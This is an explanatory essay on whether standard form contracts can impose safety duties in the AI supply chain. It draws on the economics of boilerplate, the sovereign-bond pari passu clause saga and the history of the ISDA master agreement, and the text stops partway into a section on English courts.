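# Standard form contracts as a source of safety rules in the AI supply chain

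## What is a standard form contract, and where do such contracts sit in the AI supply chain?

A standard form contract is written in advance for repeated use and signed with few or no changes. Insurance policies, bank account terms and software licences are common examples. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts model rules for private law, defines "standard terms" as those that one party prepared "in advance for general and repeated use" and that the parties actually use "without negotiation". Lawyers usually apply the word "standard" more loosely, and still use it when the parties have struck out a clause or two. Much of the wording in such forms is boilerplate, copied from one contract to the next, often without fresh thought.

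Where there is little legislation, a standard form contract that a whole industry copies can partly serve as a rulebook. Banks and funds, for instance, trade derivatives largely under the ISDA Master Agreement. Firms that build and sell artificial intelligence also contract with each other, and some of those contracts could impose safety duties. The two terms that matter most here are evaluation access, which is a right to test a model or have an independent body test it, and incident notification, which is a duty to tell another party within a set time that something has gone wrong.

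A master agreement is a standing contract whose terms govern every later transaction between the same two parties. The parties agree once on the terms that are slow to negotiate, such as liability, confidentiality and how either side may end the contract, and then sign short documents that fix price and quantity. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computers for training AI models, has a *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that leaves the details of each purchase to "order forms". TipRanks' *CoreWeave Secures Major Cloud Deal with OpenAI* (2025) describes a September 2025 purchase of up to $6.5 billion as a new order form under the existing agreement. According to CoreWeave (2025), that deal brought the total since March to about $22.4 billion.

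OpenAI had the bargaining power to negotiate its agreement with CoreWeave, and it got terms that a small customer would not, such as a short, closed list of reasons for which CoreWeave may suspend service. Yet much of the wording is CoreWeave's boilerplate. The definition of "malicious code" is identical to the one in CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, and the two definitions of "order form" differ by one phrase. CoreWeave also warrants that the health-data agreement attached to the OpenAI contract is the standard form it signs with every other customer that needs one. So it makes more sense to ask how standard each clause is than how standard the whole contract is.

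A pre-set term applies unless the parties change it. If a template gives a supplier 72 hours to report a fault, the parties can change that to thirty days or delete the duty. A legal requirement applies whatever they write. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give an example from EU data protection law, which puts the main duties on the "controller", the party in factual control of how personal data is used. AI providers typically call themselves mere "processors" in their service agreements, even where they use customers' data to improve their own service. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh the contract, but a customer who disputes the label still has to sue or turn to a regulator.

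Conversely, signing a clause modelled on a statute does not bring the signer under the statute. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) looks at African banks and technology firms, some of which fall outside the clearest reach of the EU's AI law. Those firms may still face its demands through the audit clauses, warranties and incident-notification terms in their European customers' contracts. A firm that breaks one of these terms answers to the customer, who can claim damages or leave. A regulator gets involved only if the law itself applies.

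### Who writes the text

Most AI contracts start from a text that one firm wrote for its own customers. Cobbe and colleagues describe these contracts as typically "take-it-or-leave-it", with the provider reserving the right to change the terms or withdraw the service at will. The terms may also be spread over several documents. For example, *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, draws on fourteen governing documents for nine tools. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, two years after ChatGPT's launch, Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, partners at the law firm Goodwin, compared the terms that large developers gave different customers. Individuals and small businesses got off-the-shelf terms, larger firms got an enterprise version, and only the very largest negotiated, with better protection generally costing more.

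A trade body can instead write a form for an industry, as with the ISDA form. The model share-purchase agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, an American investors' group, is another example and already includes AI wording. In its October 2024 version, according to the IAPP article, the company promises that it has used generative AI tools in line with licences and the law, and that it has not put confidential information into tools that train on it. Two parties can use such a form even if neither belongs to the association. The definition in Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of cross-border commercial law, covers such forms because it includes terms that "a third party" prepared.

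Public authorities also write contract terms, which are easily mistaken for law but apply only if the parties agree to them. UNIDROIT's *UPICC Model Clauses* provide wording for parties that want the institute's principles to govern their contract, and the sentence suggested in UNIDROIT (2004) leaves a blank for any articles they want to exclude. The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI are also a template. A public authority has more power when it is the customer, as the US General Services Administration is when it buys for federal agencies, because it can make its clause a condition of the sale, though a supplier can still decline the business.

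### The supply chain, link by link

The AI supply chain is the set of organisations that contribute to building an AI system and putting it to use. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities. Starting from 36 large model developers, they collected over 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They describe the result as a network more than a line, since the same firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. Public documents omit private deals, so the map is a better guide to who deals with whom than to the terms of their contracts.

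In a hypothetical AI supply chain, a hospital buys a triage tool, software that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The small company that makes the tool has not trained its own model. It sends the notes to a general-purpose model that runs on a large cloud company's servers. A separate developer trained that model on computers it rents from another firm. In the field's terms, the triage company is the integrator and the hospital is the deployer.

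| Pair | What joins them | Whose text |
|---|---|---|
| Computing provider and model developer | Master agreement with order forms | The provider's, heavily negotiated |
| Model developer and cloud host | Private distribution agreement | Negotiated between the two |
| Cloud host and triage company | Cloud terms, with the developer's usage policy attached | The host's and the developer's, unchanged |
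| Triage company and hospital | Purchase contract, often a master agreement | Either side's, or a template |
| Hospital and patient | Consent forms and the general law of medical care | The hospital's; nothing on the model |
| Triage company and model developer | No negotiated contract | None |
| Hospital and cloud host, developer or computing provider | No contract | None |
| Patient and anyone upstream of the hospital | No contract | None |

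The usage policy in the third row is the developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses. Depending on how the host words its terms, accepting the policy may create a direct contract between the triage company and the developer, but a limited one that mostly lists what the triage company must not do.

At the top of the table, very large firms bargain with each other, and one firm, such as Amazon, may fill two rows. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, while Amazon sells Claude to business customers through its Bedrock service. Amazon is thus both computing provider and cloud host, and the two firms have two contracts, with payments going in opposite directions.

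Bargaining mostly stops at the third row of the table. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services use standard-form contracts, at least for smaller clients, with few if any checks on who the customer is or what it intends to do with the service. Some integrators do negotiate. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper on specialised AI firms, compares companies that connect through public developer terms with companies that have a negotiated contract, which can set support commitments, limits on data use and termination procedures. Even under a negotiated contract, the platform usually keeps control of the ranking rules and evaluation criteria.

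Further down the supply chain, the buyer may regain some bargaining power. A hospital group is a large customer for a small software company, and it can attach an AI addendum, a supplement that business customers now add to ordinary service contracts. According to the IAPP article, customers may use these addenda to ask the vendor to report any issue affecting the reliability, safety or security of the system.

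### What a clause can reach

Suppose the hospital gets that promise, with a 72-hour limit. The developer later updates the model, and the new version underrates chest pain in older women. The developer's engineers notice within a week. The developer has no contract with the hospital, so it has no contractual duty to tell the hospital. It may have to notify the cloud host, if their distribution agreement requires it. The triage company did promise to tell the hospital, but it can only report what it knows, and nobody has promised to tell the triage company.

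The usual fix is a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to put the same duty into its contracts with its own suppliers. The hospital would require the triage company to obtain a 72-hour promise from the cloud host, and to require the host to obtain one from the developer. ("Down" refers to tiers of subcontractors, though in the AI supply chain the duty passes upstream.) CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI uses this kind of clause for confidentiality. Either side may share the other's secrets with subcontractors and suppliers only if those recipients are already under restrictions "no less restrictive" than those in the main agreement.

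The same contract's incident reporting terms are narrower. OpenAI must use commercially reasonable efforts to tell CoreWeave of a security incident affecting CoreWeave's services, systems or secrets, and must do so within 72 hours of learning about it. CoreWeave must give notice "without undue delay", but the words that follow are redacted in the public copy. A "security incident" means, roughly, lost or exposed confidential information or a break-in at a subcontractor's site, so a model giving dangerous advice does not count.

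A flow-down clause also needs every company in the chain to agree to it, and the triage company buys on terms it cannot change. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this imbalance to dependence, because the customer may rely on the provider for the core of its product, while the provider has many customers and hardly needs any one of them. The duty therefore tends to stop at the first contract that the weaker side cannot amend. The triage company can refuse the hospital's clause, or sign it and carry a risk it cannot control. It could look for another host, but Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that changing model providers can mean retraining, new evaluations and rebuilt software, which deters even well-resourced firms.

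European law makes the problem more serious by placing final responsibility for a high-risk system on the firm that integrates the model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this with a bank for software that screens job applicants. They found that the integrator depends on the model's developer for technical information it needs to show compliance, and that any gap also affects the deployer and the people the system assesses.

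Privity is the rule that, with exceptions, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. In the triage case, the hospital can sue the triage company for a broken promise, and the triage company can sue the host if the host made a promise too. Each claim is subject to its own cap on damages, and if the triage company goes bankrupt, the hospital cannot simply sue the developer instead. The patient has no contract claim against anyone in the upper rows. However, a contract can expressly give an outsider the right to enforce a term, and an injured person can sue for negligence without a contract, though they must first know whom to sue.

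A firm in the AI supply chain generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps the next firm along, but often nothing beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which an actor cannot see the "accountability horizon". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this limited view partly to commercial confidentiality, which keeps knowledge of risks from reaching the user. Contracts add to the secrecy. CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed to treat even the existence of their agreement as confidential, and outsiders can read it only because CoreWeave filed a redacted copy with the US securities regulator.

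Hopkins and colleagues constructed their own hospital example. A hospital uses one company's tool to turn doctors' speech into notes and another company's tool to predict sepsis from patient records. The speech company ships an update that improves performance overall but mishears some medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The sepsis predictions get worse, and hospitals let their contracts lapse. The sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists. A flow-down clause in the sepsis contract would not have helped, because the speech company does not supply the sepsis company. The hospital has a contract with each company, and only a matching duty in both contracts, such as notice before any update, would have addressed the problem. This is a fair argument for common wording, because the two companies' promises have to fit together even though the companies never deal with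 each other.

### De facto governance

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) uses "private governance" for any case where a firm's contractual and technical decisions fix socially significant conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. A single developer's usage policy fits that definition. De facto governance is narrower and covers only rules that bind because nearly everyone signs them, though no law requires it. It excludes clauses that a statute requires, templates that experts praise but few firms adopt, and any one developer's policy unless its rivals' policies converge on the same rule. The narrower sense is the useful one for asking whether contracts can substitute for missing law, since a safety duty that binds only one supplier's customers doesn't change what anyone else must do.

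Contracts might spread good safety practice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the current focus on legislation underrates private law, since contracts already govern the detailed dealings between organisations that use AI. If most buyers asked for the same notice of faults and the same right to test, a developer would face the same demands from many customers, and a small triage company would get protection it could not have negotiated alone. The experience of the African suppliers in Okoro and Radeljić's study suggests that this can work, though a statute backs their customers' demands.

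The same mechanism could just as easily spread weak terms. Hopkins and colleagues warn that model providers can use opaque or non-negotiable terms to disclaim responsibility, and that with limited competition they face little pressure to offer better ones. If those terms became standard, a later buyer who wanted evaluation access would have to ask for an exception.

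## Why do standard terms spread, and why are they slow to change?

A buyer who asks for an exception to a standard term usually gives something up, even when the exception is the better term. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) attributes this loss to two kinds of benefit that a term offers simply because it is common.

Learning benefits come from a term's past use. A firm that copies a familiar term saves drafting time and avoids mistakes in the wording. Courts may already have ruled on what the term means, and investors know how to price it. Network benefits come from future use. If many firms keep the term for years, lawyers stay practised in it and can advise on it more cheaply, investors stay familiar with it, and courts keep ruling on how it applies to new situations as business changes. Early users create learning benefits for later users without being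 compensated, whereas network benefits reach everyone who uses the term at the same time.

A term can offer both benefits and still be a poor one. Business conditions may change while the old wording stays, or the version that everyone copied may have been weak from the start. A term that suits most firms can also become so common that firms with unusual needs adopt it even though another would suit them better.

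### Why nobody moves first

Suppose, for illustration, that 101 firms all use an old term. Its content is worth 5 to each firm, and each of the 100 other users adds 0.05, so every firm gets 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10. A better term then appears, with content worth 8. A firm that adopts it alone gets only 8, because no other firm uses it, and so loses 2 by switching. If all 101 firms switched, each would get 8 + 5 = 13.

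If *n* of the other 100 firms have adopted the new term, a firm gets 5 + 0.05 × (100 − *n*) by staying and 8 + 0.05 × *n* by moving. Both equal 9 at *n* = 20. Once 21 others have moved, each remaining firm gains by following, and every firm ends up with 13. Firms that move before then get less than they would by staying, so the change needs either some firms willing to take that loss or an organisation that can get a large group to move together.

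Whether a poor term survives depends heavily on how much a firm benefits from each other user of the term, so each case has to be checked separately. If that benefit were 0.02 per user instead of 0.05, the old term would be worth only 7, and any firm would switch on its own. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, studied event risk covenants, clauses from the late 1980s that protect bondholders against events such as a takeover that loads the company with debt. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network effects, and for switching costs. They also found that underwriters, the banks that sell new bonds to investors, significantly influenced which terms firms chose.

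### The pari passu clause

The best-known test concerns the *pari passu* (Latin for "on an equal footing") clause in sovereign bonds, the debt that governments sell to investors. In the traditional wording, a government promises that its notes "rank and will rank without any preference among themselves" and equally with its other comparable foreign debt. Rank decides who gets paid first when a company goes bankrupt. Countries cannot go bankrupt in that way, so it is hard to tell what the promise gives a bondholder.

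A country that cannot pay its debts usually offers creditors new bonds worth less than the old ones. Creditors who refuse are known as holdouts. In September 2000 the hedge fund Elliott, a holdout against Peru, used the clause in the Brussels court of appeal. According to Flandreau's history of the episode, Elliott persuaded the court to stop Peru's financial agent from paying interest to the creditors who had accepted the new bonds unless Elliott received a proportional payment too.

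NML Capital, an Elliott affiliate, later made a similar argument against Argentina in New York. Argentina replied that the clause only forbade it to pass a law lowering the bonds' legal rank. The trial court sided with NML in December 2011, and the federal appeals court affirmed in 2012. Both courts gave weight to the word "payment" in Argentina's version of the clause. Under the ruling, Argentina could not pay the creditors who had accepted its restructuring without also paying NML. An ordinary order to pay is nearly useless against a country, but blocking payments to other creditors puts real pressure on it. The ruling also gave creditors a reason to refuse the next restructuring. Most of the market thought the courts had misread the clause. The appeals court pointed out that governments and lenders were free to write a different one.

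Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, studied what governments and their lawyers then did. They collected 829 bond offerings by 92 countries from June 2011 to December 2016 and kept the 691 under foreign law, such as that of New York or England, since a country can rewrite its own law later. They sorted the clauses by wording into four types and recorded every change a country made to its earlier text.

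| Wording | Effect, read literally | 2011 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks equally | Protects legal rank only | 23% | 18% | 69% |
| Ranks equally "in right of payment" | Unclear before the ruling; afterwards, perhaps a right to proportional payment | 30% | 34% | 8% |
| Ranks and pays equally | A right to proportional payment | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Any of these, subject to mandatory law | The country can limit the promise by changing its own law | 47% | 47% | 21% |

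The study tested two explanations of why the wordings differed. If governments had chosen them deliberately, those with the "payment" wording would be expected to redraft it to restore the moderate risk they had meant to accept, and the others would be expected to keep theirs. If the differences had arisen by accident as clauses were copied, all the governments would be expected to move to one version eventually.

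For almost three years, hardly anyone did either. Up to September 2014, only three countries with the "payment" wording dropped it, and the wording was more common in 2013 than before the ruling. It appeared in 119 of the 395 offerings from 2012 to 2014. A few countries kept the clause unchanged but added a warning to investors or a statement of how they understood it. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017) write in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* that governments issued "trillions of dollars" of bonds with an uncorrected clause in the meantime.

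Then the wording changed quickly. In August 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a standard clause based on the traditional wording. That October, lawyers and officials discussed reform at Columbia Law School, at the annual gathering of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and at the New York Federal Reserve. By 2016 more than two-thirds of offerings had the plain "ranks equally" version. Twelve countries even removed the exception for mandatory law, which exposed them to more risk from holdouts. This suggests they had not chosen the exception on purpose.

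Other influences complicate the study's findings. Two of the researchers had organised the Columbia meeting to find out why the clause had not changed, and they acknowledge that the meeting may have helped to change it. The IMF was also publishing reports on which countries had adopted the version it favoured. The researchers tested for IMF pressure and found that 22 of the 24 countries that switched to the plain version had also taken further steps against the ruling, ones the IMF was not pushing for, which suggests most of them wanted the change anyway. A harder problem is that network benefits alone could produce the move to one wording. In the numerical example, a firm that slightly preferred the old term would still leave it once enough others had gone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that change was slow and needed coordination than that the four wordings always meant the same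 thing.

### Terms that nobody understands

Choi and colleagues think the pari passu clause was unusually hard to fix because it had become a "contractual black hole", their name for a standard term that has lost most or all of its meaning. Two processes produce such terms. In rote use, lawyers repeat a clause for decades because it is on the checklist, with no court or industry body confirming what it is for. Meanwhile, random variation occurs when a drafter who does not know the clause's purpose adjusts a phrase, the client has no reason to check, and lawyers copy the adjusted version into the next deal.

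More than two hundred interviews for Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) show how little attention anyone paid to clauses like pari passu. The title comes from a lawyer who said a computer program lets a junior colleague produce a standard bond contract in that time. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent work, most of the practitioners could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. Many had stories about where it came from, but Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, found those stories inaccurate.

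In Kahan and Klausner's account, firms keep an old term because they value its familiarity. Black hole terms persist for another reason. Investors attach no value to the exact words of such a term, so firms should lose almost nothing by changing them. But a court has so little evidence of what the term means that any new wording becomes a clue to the meaning of the old wording.

The reaction to the Brussels ruling gives some support to this view. Lawyers considered either rewording the pari passu clause or changing the voting rules so that a large majority of bondholders, say 75 percent, could approve a restructuring, where New York-law bonds had required unanimity. The voting rules were several pages long and raised difficult questions about who could vote, but everyone understood what they did. The market changed them in about two and a half years and left the one-line pari passu clause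 alone. Choi and colleagues concede that the two clauses serve different purposes and that other explanations are possible.

### Why the lawyers left it alone

The lawyers whom Gulati and Scott interviewed gave several reasons for the delay. Bond markets value uniformity, and nobody knew how investors would treat a country that changed its clause alone. Many of the lawyers expected a higher court to correct the mistake and thought it too early to redraft. They also worried that if a country with billions in outstanding bonds adopted a new clause, the change would suggest that the old one meant what NML claimed. The bankers and officials who arrange a bond issue want to raise the money and earn their fees, and somebody else will probably be in charge when the country runs into trouble.

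*Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (Adams 2014), a review of the book by a specialist in contract language, called the lawyers' explanations unconvincing. Some data do support the worry about old debt. Before October 2014, countries that had sold no bonds in the previous five years or so used the "payment" wording in 13.5 percent of their offerings, while those that had sold bonds used it in 32.9 percent. The gap disappeared after the October meetings. Waiting for the courts looks worse in hindsight, because five years had passed by the time the trial judge explained, in December 2016, that the order had rested partly on Argentina's misconduct towards its creditors.

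Kahan and Klausner had already suggested another reason, which the lawyers were less likely to volunteer. Clients can rarely judge a contract when they sign it, so they later judge the lawyer by how the contract turned out. A standard term has a narrower range of outcomes than a new one. A lawyer who cannot spread career risk across many clients may therefore prefer the standard term even when the new one would be better for the client on average.

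If careers and fees matter this much, lawyers should revise faster where clients watch them more closely. In *Revising Boilerplate*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2020) studied "no recourse" clauses in company takeovers, which shield the investors behind the signing parties by limiting claims to those parties. Lawyers revised these clauses more in sales of private companies, where the paper suggests a lawyer's interests are likely to be closer to the client's. Widespread change also followed industry-wide events that led lawyers to expect that others were about to revise, and it seemed to go faster where large law firms were involved. Scott, Choi and Gulati call the study preliminary, but the pattern is the same as in the bond market.

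### Do such terms really lack meaning?

Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, doubts that anyone can reliably tell a black hole term from one that merely looks like it. Parties sometimes leave a term vague on purpose because they would rather settle a question if it arises than pay to settle it in advance. In other markets, private arbitrators decide most disputes and keep their reasoning confidential, so terms go without public interpretation. Parties may also keep a term they consider useless because the other side may take a proposal to delete it as a sign that they expect a lawsuit, and ask for protective changes of its own. Bernstein is also wary of drawing general lessons from one clause, since other markets have learned to amend their standard forms more quickly and with less argument.

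Marcel Kahan has also defended the idea that the pari passu wordings were real choices. In work that Choi and colleagues discuss, he and Shmuel Leshem argue that the clause balances two dangers. If restructuring is too easy, governments may borrow carelessly, and if it is too hard, a country in real distress cannot get relief. Different countries might therefore sensibly want different wordings. Choi and colleagues answer that, on this theory, investors should have demanded the strictest clauses from newcomers to the market, such as Mongolia, Ethiopia and Rwanda, but newcomers had milder ones. That seems a good reply, though it relies on only 52 offerings.

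Some writers take a position in between. *Pari Passu Clauses as Skeuomorphs* (Baird, 2017) likens the clause to a skeuomorph, a design feature that survives after its function has gone. *Consequential Damages Clauses* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues, 2024) examines whether lawyers design or merely copy the clauses in merger agreements that waive damages for indirect losses. West (2024), a practitioner, replied that such clauses start with a purpose, catch on, and then stay in contracts without further thought. On this account, a well-designed term can become a black hole over time.

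Later evidence suggests that the bond market still has the problem. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2023), in *Contractual Howlers*, found many gaps and errors in the Russian government bonds outstanding in 2022. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Contractual Landmines*, examined a sample of current sovereign bonds. They found plain drafting errors and terms carried over from corporate deals where they made more sense. They also found vague changes to the standard language that look deliberate and make it easier for a government not to pay. Such a change can go unnoticed for years, until the government resists payment and uses it as leverage. This complicates the authors' earlier account, in which most variation was accidental. If one side can add a favourable change to a form that the other side assumes is standard, it can benefit from the other side's careless copying.

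The same three authors reviewed the field in 2024, in an article that a Jotwell contributor recommended. Scholars had long assumed that large firms' standard forms worked much like contracts drafted for a single deal, and had directed their criticism at consumer contracts. A growing body of work now questions that assumption. More recently, Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati drew on about 170 interviews to argue that lawyers assemble contract provisions from earlier deals, often without much review. Adams, in *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else*, accepts this observation but blames the habit of copying, which he says affects contracts of every kind, rather than the forms themselves.

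### Trade bodies and law firms as drafters

Nearly all of this evidence comes from contracts that law firms drafted for one client at a time. A law firm that improves a clause pays for the work, and its competitors can copy the result for free. *The Role of Nonprofits*, a 2006 article by Kevin Davis, argued that profit-seeking drafters therefore invest too little in contract terms, and pointed to nonprofit bodies, particularly trade associations, as an alternative source.

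Drahozal (2023) applied the point to black hole terms in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*. Trade associations are more likely than law firms to be nonprofits, and to write either a standard for the whole industry or a specialised type of clause. Drahozal expects each of these features to make black holes less likely to form and to make revision more likely after a court misinterprets a clause. Part of the reason is that a single official text leaves less room for variants to accumulate, and a body that maintains only a few clauses can more easily remember their purpose.

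Bernstein gives an example from the American grain trade, where the National Grain and Feed Association runs its own arbitration system and posts its arbitrators' reasoned decisions online. When a trade rule is unclear or leads to a bad result, the arbitrators apply it as written and suggest that the association's rules committee reconsider it, which the committee usually does. No such committee oversaw the pari passu clause. Lawyers had wording to agree on once a trade body had published a standard clause and the IMF was promoting the same wording, but the new wording applied only to new bonds. ISDA, the derivatives trade body, can also change existing contracts, because its protocols amend them among all the firms that sign the protocol.

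Drahozal's argument is mostly a prediction, and weaknesses in trade bodies could undermine it. Their members may have opposing interests, volunteers do much of the drafting, and a text that needs wide approval may stay vague on the points that matter most. The capital market association published its clause almost three years after the trial court's ruling. If larger firms dominate a trade body, it could also produce a clear, well-maintained form that favours them.

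A company that writes its own form for all its customers can change it without asking its rivals. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, followed a large sample of business and consumer forms over seven years. Sellers were more likely to revise the terms that gave them a chance to learn from experience, and interviews with the companies' in-house lawyers supported this. But the sellers were learning about their own costs and risks. A seller has much less to learn from when a weak term mainly harms someone further along the chain, as a weak safety term in an AI contract might.

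## How did one master agreement come to set the rules of derivatives trading?

Derivatives dealers also began with a separate form for each firm but gave that up within a few years. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. It is "over-the-counter" when two parties agree on it privately instead of trading it on an exchange.

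An early and common kind of derivative was the interest rate swap. Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed £100 million at a rate that changes every six months, and fears that the rate will rise. It agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 4 per cent a year on £100 million and to receive the changing rate on the same amount. Neither side lends the other the £100 million, which is called "notional" because it is used only to calculate the payments. If the changing rate for the next six months is 5 per cent a year, the bank owes £2.5 million and the manufacturer owes £2 million, so the bank pays the £500,000 difference.

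### From a dictionary to a contract

The first modern over-the-counter derivative was a swap between IBM and the World Bank in 1981. Dealers soon had their own contract templates, and lawyers had to reconcile two of them for every trade. ISDA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), an anniversary issue of the association's magazine, collects the founders' memories of the period. Traders agreed swaps verbally and left the paperwork for later, and some swaps ended before anyone had signed a contract. If a party failed before signing, nobody could be sure what terms applied. One confirmation ran to about 200 pages. Jeffrey Golden, who helped to draft the first ISDA documents, recalls that lawyers often fought for their own wording just because they knew it.

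In March 1984, ten dealers met for a day in Palm Beach, Florida. They included Salomon Brothers, Goldman Sachs, Citicorp and one British firm, Kleinwort Benson. Lawyers began attending in July. Gelpern, a law professor writing in 2009, counts eighteen large financial firms and four law firms at the early meetings. On either count, only dealers and their lawyers took part, and no customers did.

The dealers first tried to merge their contracts into one, but the draft looked so much like one firm's form that the project nearly ended. Golden and Dan Cunningham, both of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, then proposed that the group agree on vocabulary first. In 1985 the group published a 26-page code of definitions that parties could copy into their own contracts. A dealer could use the code and keep its own form, so no firm had to bear the usual loss from switching first. That May, the ten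 dealers incorporated ISDA, then called the International Swap Dealers Association, partly to own the copyright in the code.

The first complete contracts came in 1987. One covered dollar interest rate swaps under New York law. The other, which developed from a London group's work, covered several currencies and let the parties choose English or New York law. The market soon settled on the London version. The 1992 edition covered any kind of derivative, so two firms could put all their trades under one contract. ISDA revised it in 2002 after a series of financial crises, but according to Gelpern, many non-dealers kept the 1992 edition because they thought the new one favoured dealers too much.

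### The parts of the form

| Part | What it settles | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Master agreement | Printed terms on payment, default and termination | Every trade between the two parties |
| Schedule | The parties' own choices and changes | Every trade between the two parties |
| Definitions | ISDA's dictionary for one type of product | Each trade that refers to it |
| Confirmation | Price, amount and dates | One trade |
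| Credit support annex | The collateral, such as cash, that a party hands over as its debt to the other grows | Every trade it covers, if the parties sign one |

The parties leave the printed master agreement unchanged and write their changes into the schedule, where most of the bargaining happens. A reader can therefore find every departure from the standard in one place. ISDA can also update the definitions for one product without changing the master agreement, which may govern a relationship for ten to fifteen years.

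Gelpern points out that under this structure, traders may never see the master agreement and lawyers may know little about the economics of the trades, so few people in a firm understand the whole contract. A term in the wrong document may have no effect. According to GlobalCapital's *Seven Deadly Sins Of ISDA Negotiations*, most firms have a policy of finishing the master agreement before they start trading, but even the most conservative dealers ignore it at some point.

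### What happens when one side fails

The master agreement lists the events of default that let the other party end the trades, such as non-payment, a broken promise or bankruptcy. One of them, cross-default, covers a party's default on debts to other lenders. If the manufacturer's schedule sets a cross-default threshold of £10 million and the manufacturer defaults on a £12 million loan from another lender, the swap bank can end the swap without waiting for the manufacturer to miss a payment on it.

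Under the single-agreement clause, all the trades between two parties form one contract. If each trade were a separate contract, an official running a bankrupt firm could demand payment on the trades that favoured the firm and refuse to honour the rest. Treating them as one contract supports close-out netting, which ends all the trades and replaces them with a single sum that one party owes the other. The party that ends the trades values each one, broadly by what a replacement would cost. Golden recalls that the early drafters wanted these valuations to come from dealers rather than judges, to get them quickly.

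Suppose a solvent firm owes a bankrupt firm 10 on one trade, and the bankrupt firm owes it 8 on another. The bankrupt firm's creditors recover 40 per cent of their claims. Without netting, the solvent firm pays the full 10 and gets back 40 per cent of 8, or 3.2, so it pays 6.8 on balance. With netting, it pays 2.

The difference of 4.8 comes out of the money available to the bankrupt firm's other creditors. It equals the overlap between the two debts, 8, multiplied by the 60 per cent that an ordinary creditor would lose. The difference is the same if the debts run the other way. A solvent firm that owes 8 and is owed 10 pays 4 on balance without netting, but receives 0.8 with it. Netting therefore shifts a loss to creditors who have no offsetting trades, such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice. The argument for netting is that dealers have huge numbers of offsetting trades with each other,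 and that one dealer's failure would otherwise do much more damage to the rest.

### How the form became close to law

Two firms cannot simply use a contract to override the bankruptcy law that protects other creditors, so ISDA also sought legal opinions and new legislation. In 1990 it obtained opinions on whether netting was enforceable in nine countries, and by 2009 it had them for more than forty. Gelpern notes that only ISDA's members may rely on these opinions, which gives firms a reason to join. ISDA published a model netting statute in 1996 and campaigned for such laws in many countries. Japan passed one in 1998. In the United States, derivatives are generally exempt from the freeze that bankruptcy imposes on other creditors.

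Bank regulators then made the form more valuable. Banks must hold capital against what they might lose if a counterparty fails. In the example, the solvent firm's exposure is 8 without netting and zero with it. At the end of 1995 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, began to recognise netting in these calculations. Habib Motani, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 edition, calls this the catalyst that brought in more firms. Public rules therefore contributed a good deal to the form's spread, as did the network benefits of a common text.

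By 2012, about 90 per cent of over-the-counter derivatives used ISDA's terms (Braithwaite 2012, *OTC derivatives, the courts and regulatory reform*). These derivatives then totalled $648 trillion in notional amounts, like the £100 million in the swap, but the payments are far smaller.

ISDA's protocols, which change contracts already in force, began with the euro. Before it replaced eleven national currencies in 1999, lawyers feared that some parties would use the change as an excuse to abandon their trades. Renegotiating tens of thousands of contracts one by one was impractical, so ISDA published the first protocol in 1998. Firms signed up by sending a letter to ISDA, not to each other. English law normally requires one party to make an offer and the other to accept it, so the lawyers needed a precedent. They found it in a court case about an 1894 yacht race in which one yacht sank another.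 The court made the owner at fault pay under the race rules because both owners had accepted them, though they had no contract with each other in the usual sense. ISDA had 407 members at the time, and 1,139 firms and other bodies signed the protocol.

Governments came to take the form's wording into account. In October 1998 Japan was about to nationalise Long-Term Credit Bank, which had derivatives with a notional value of at least $450 billion on ISDA forms. The literal translation of the government's takeover power, "special public administration", could have counted as an event of default. Officials feared that a rush to end the trades would hurt the yen and push up interest rates. Gelpern writes that they worked with ISDA and chose the words "temporary nationalization" instead. ISDA then publicly endorsed the approach, and the rush did not happen.

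### How English courts read the form

The American grain trade association has its own arbitrators settle members' disputes, but the ISDA form sends disputes to the courts of England or New York unless the parties choose otherwise. ISDA therefore depends on judges it does not appoint. In 1991 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had no legal power to enter into swaps. The ruling also voided about 400 swaps made by an estimated 77 other councils, and banks faced large losses on contracts they had assumed were valid.

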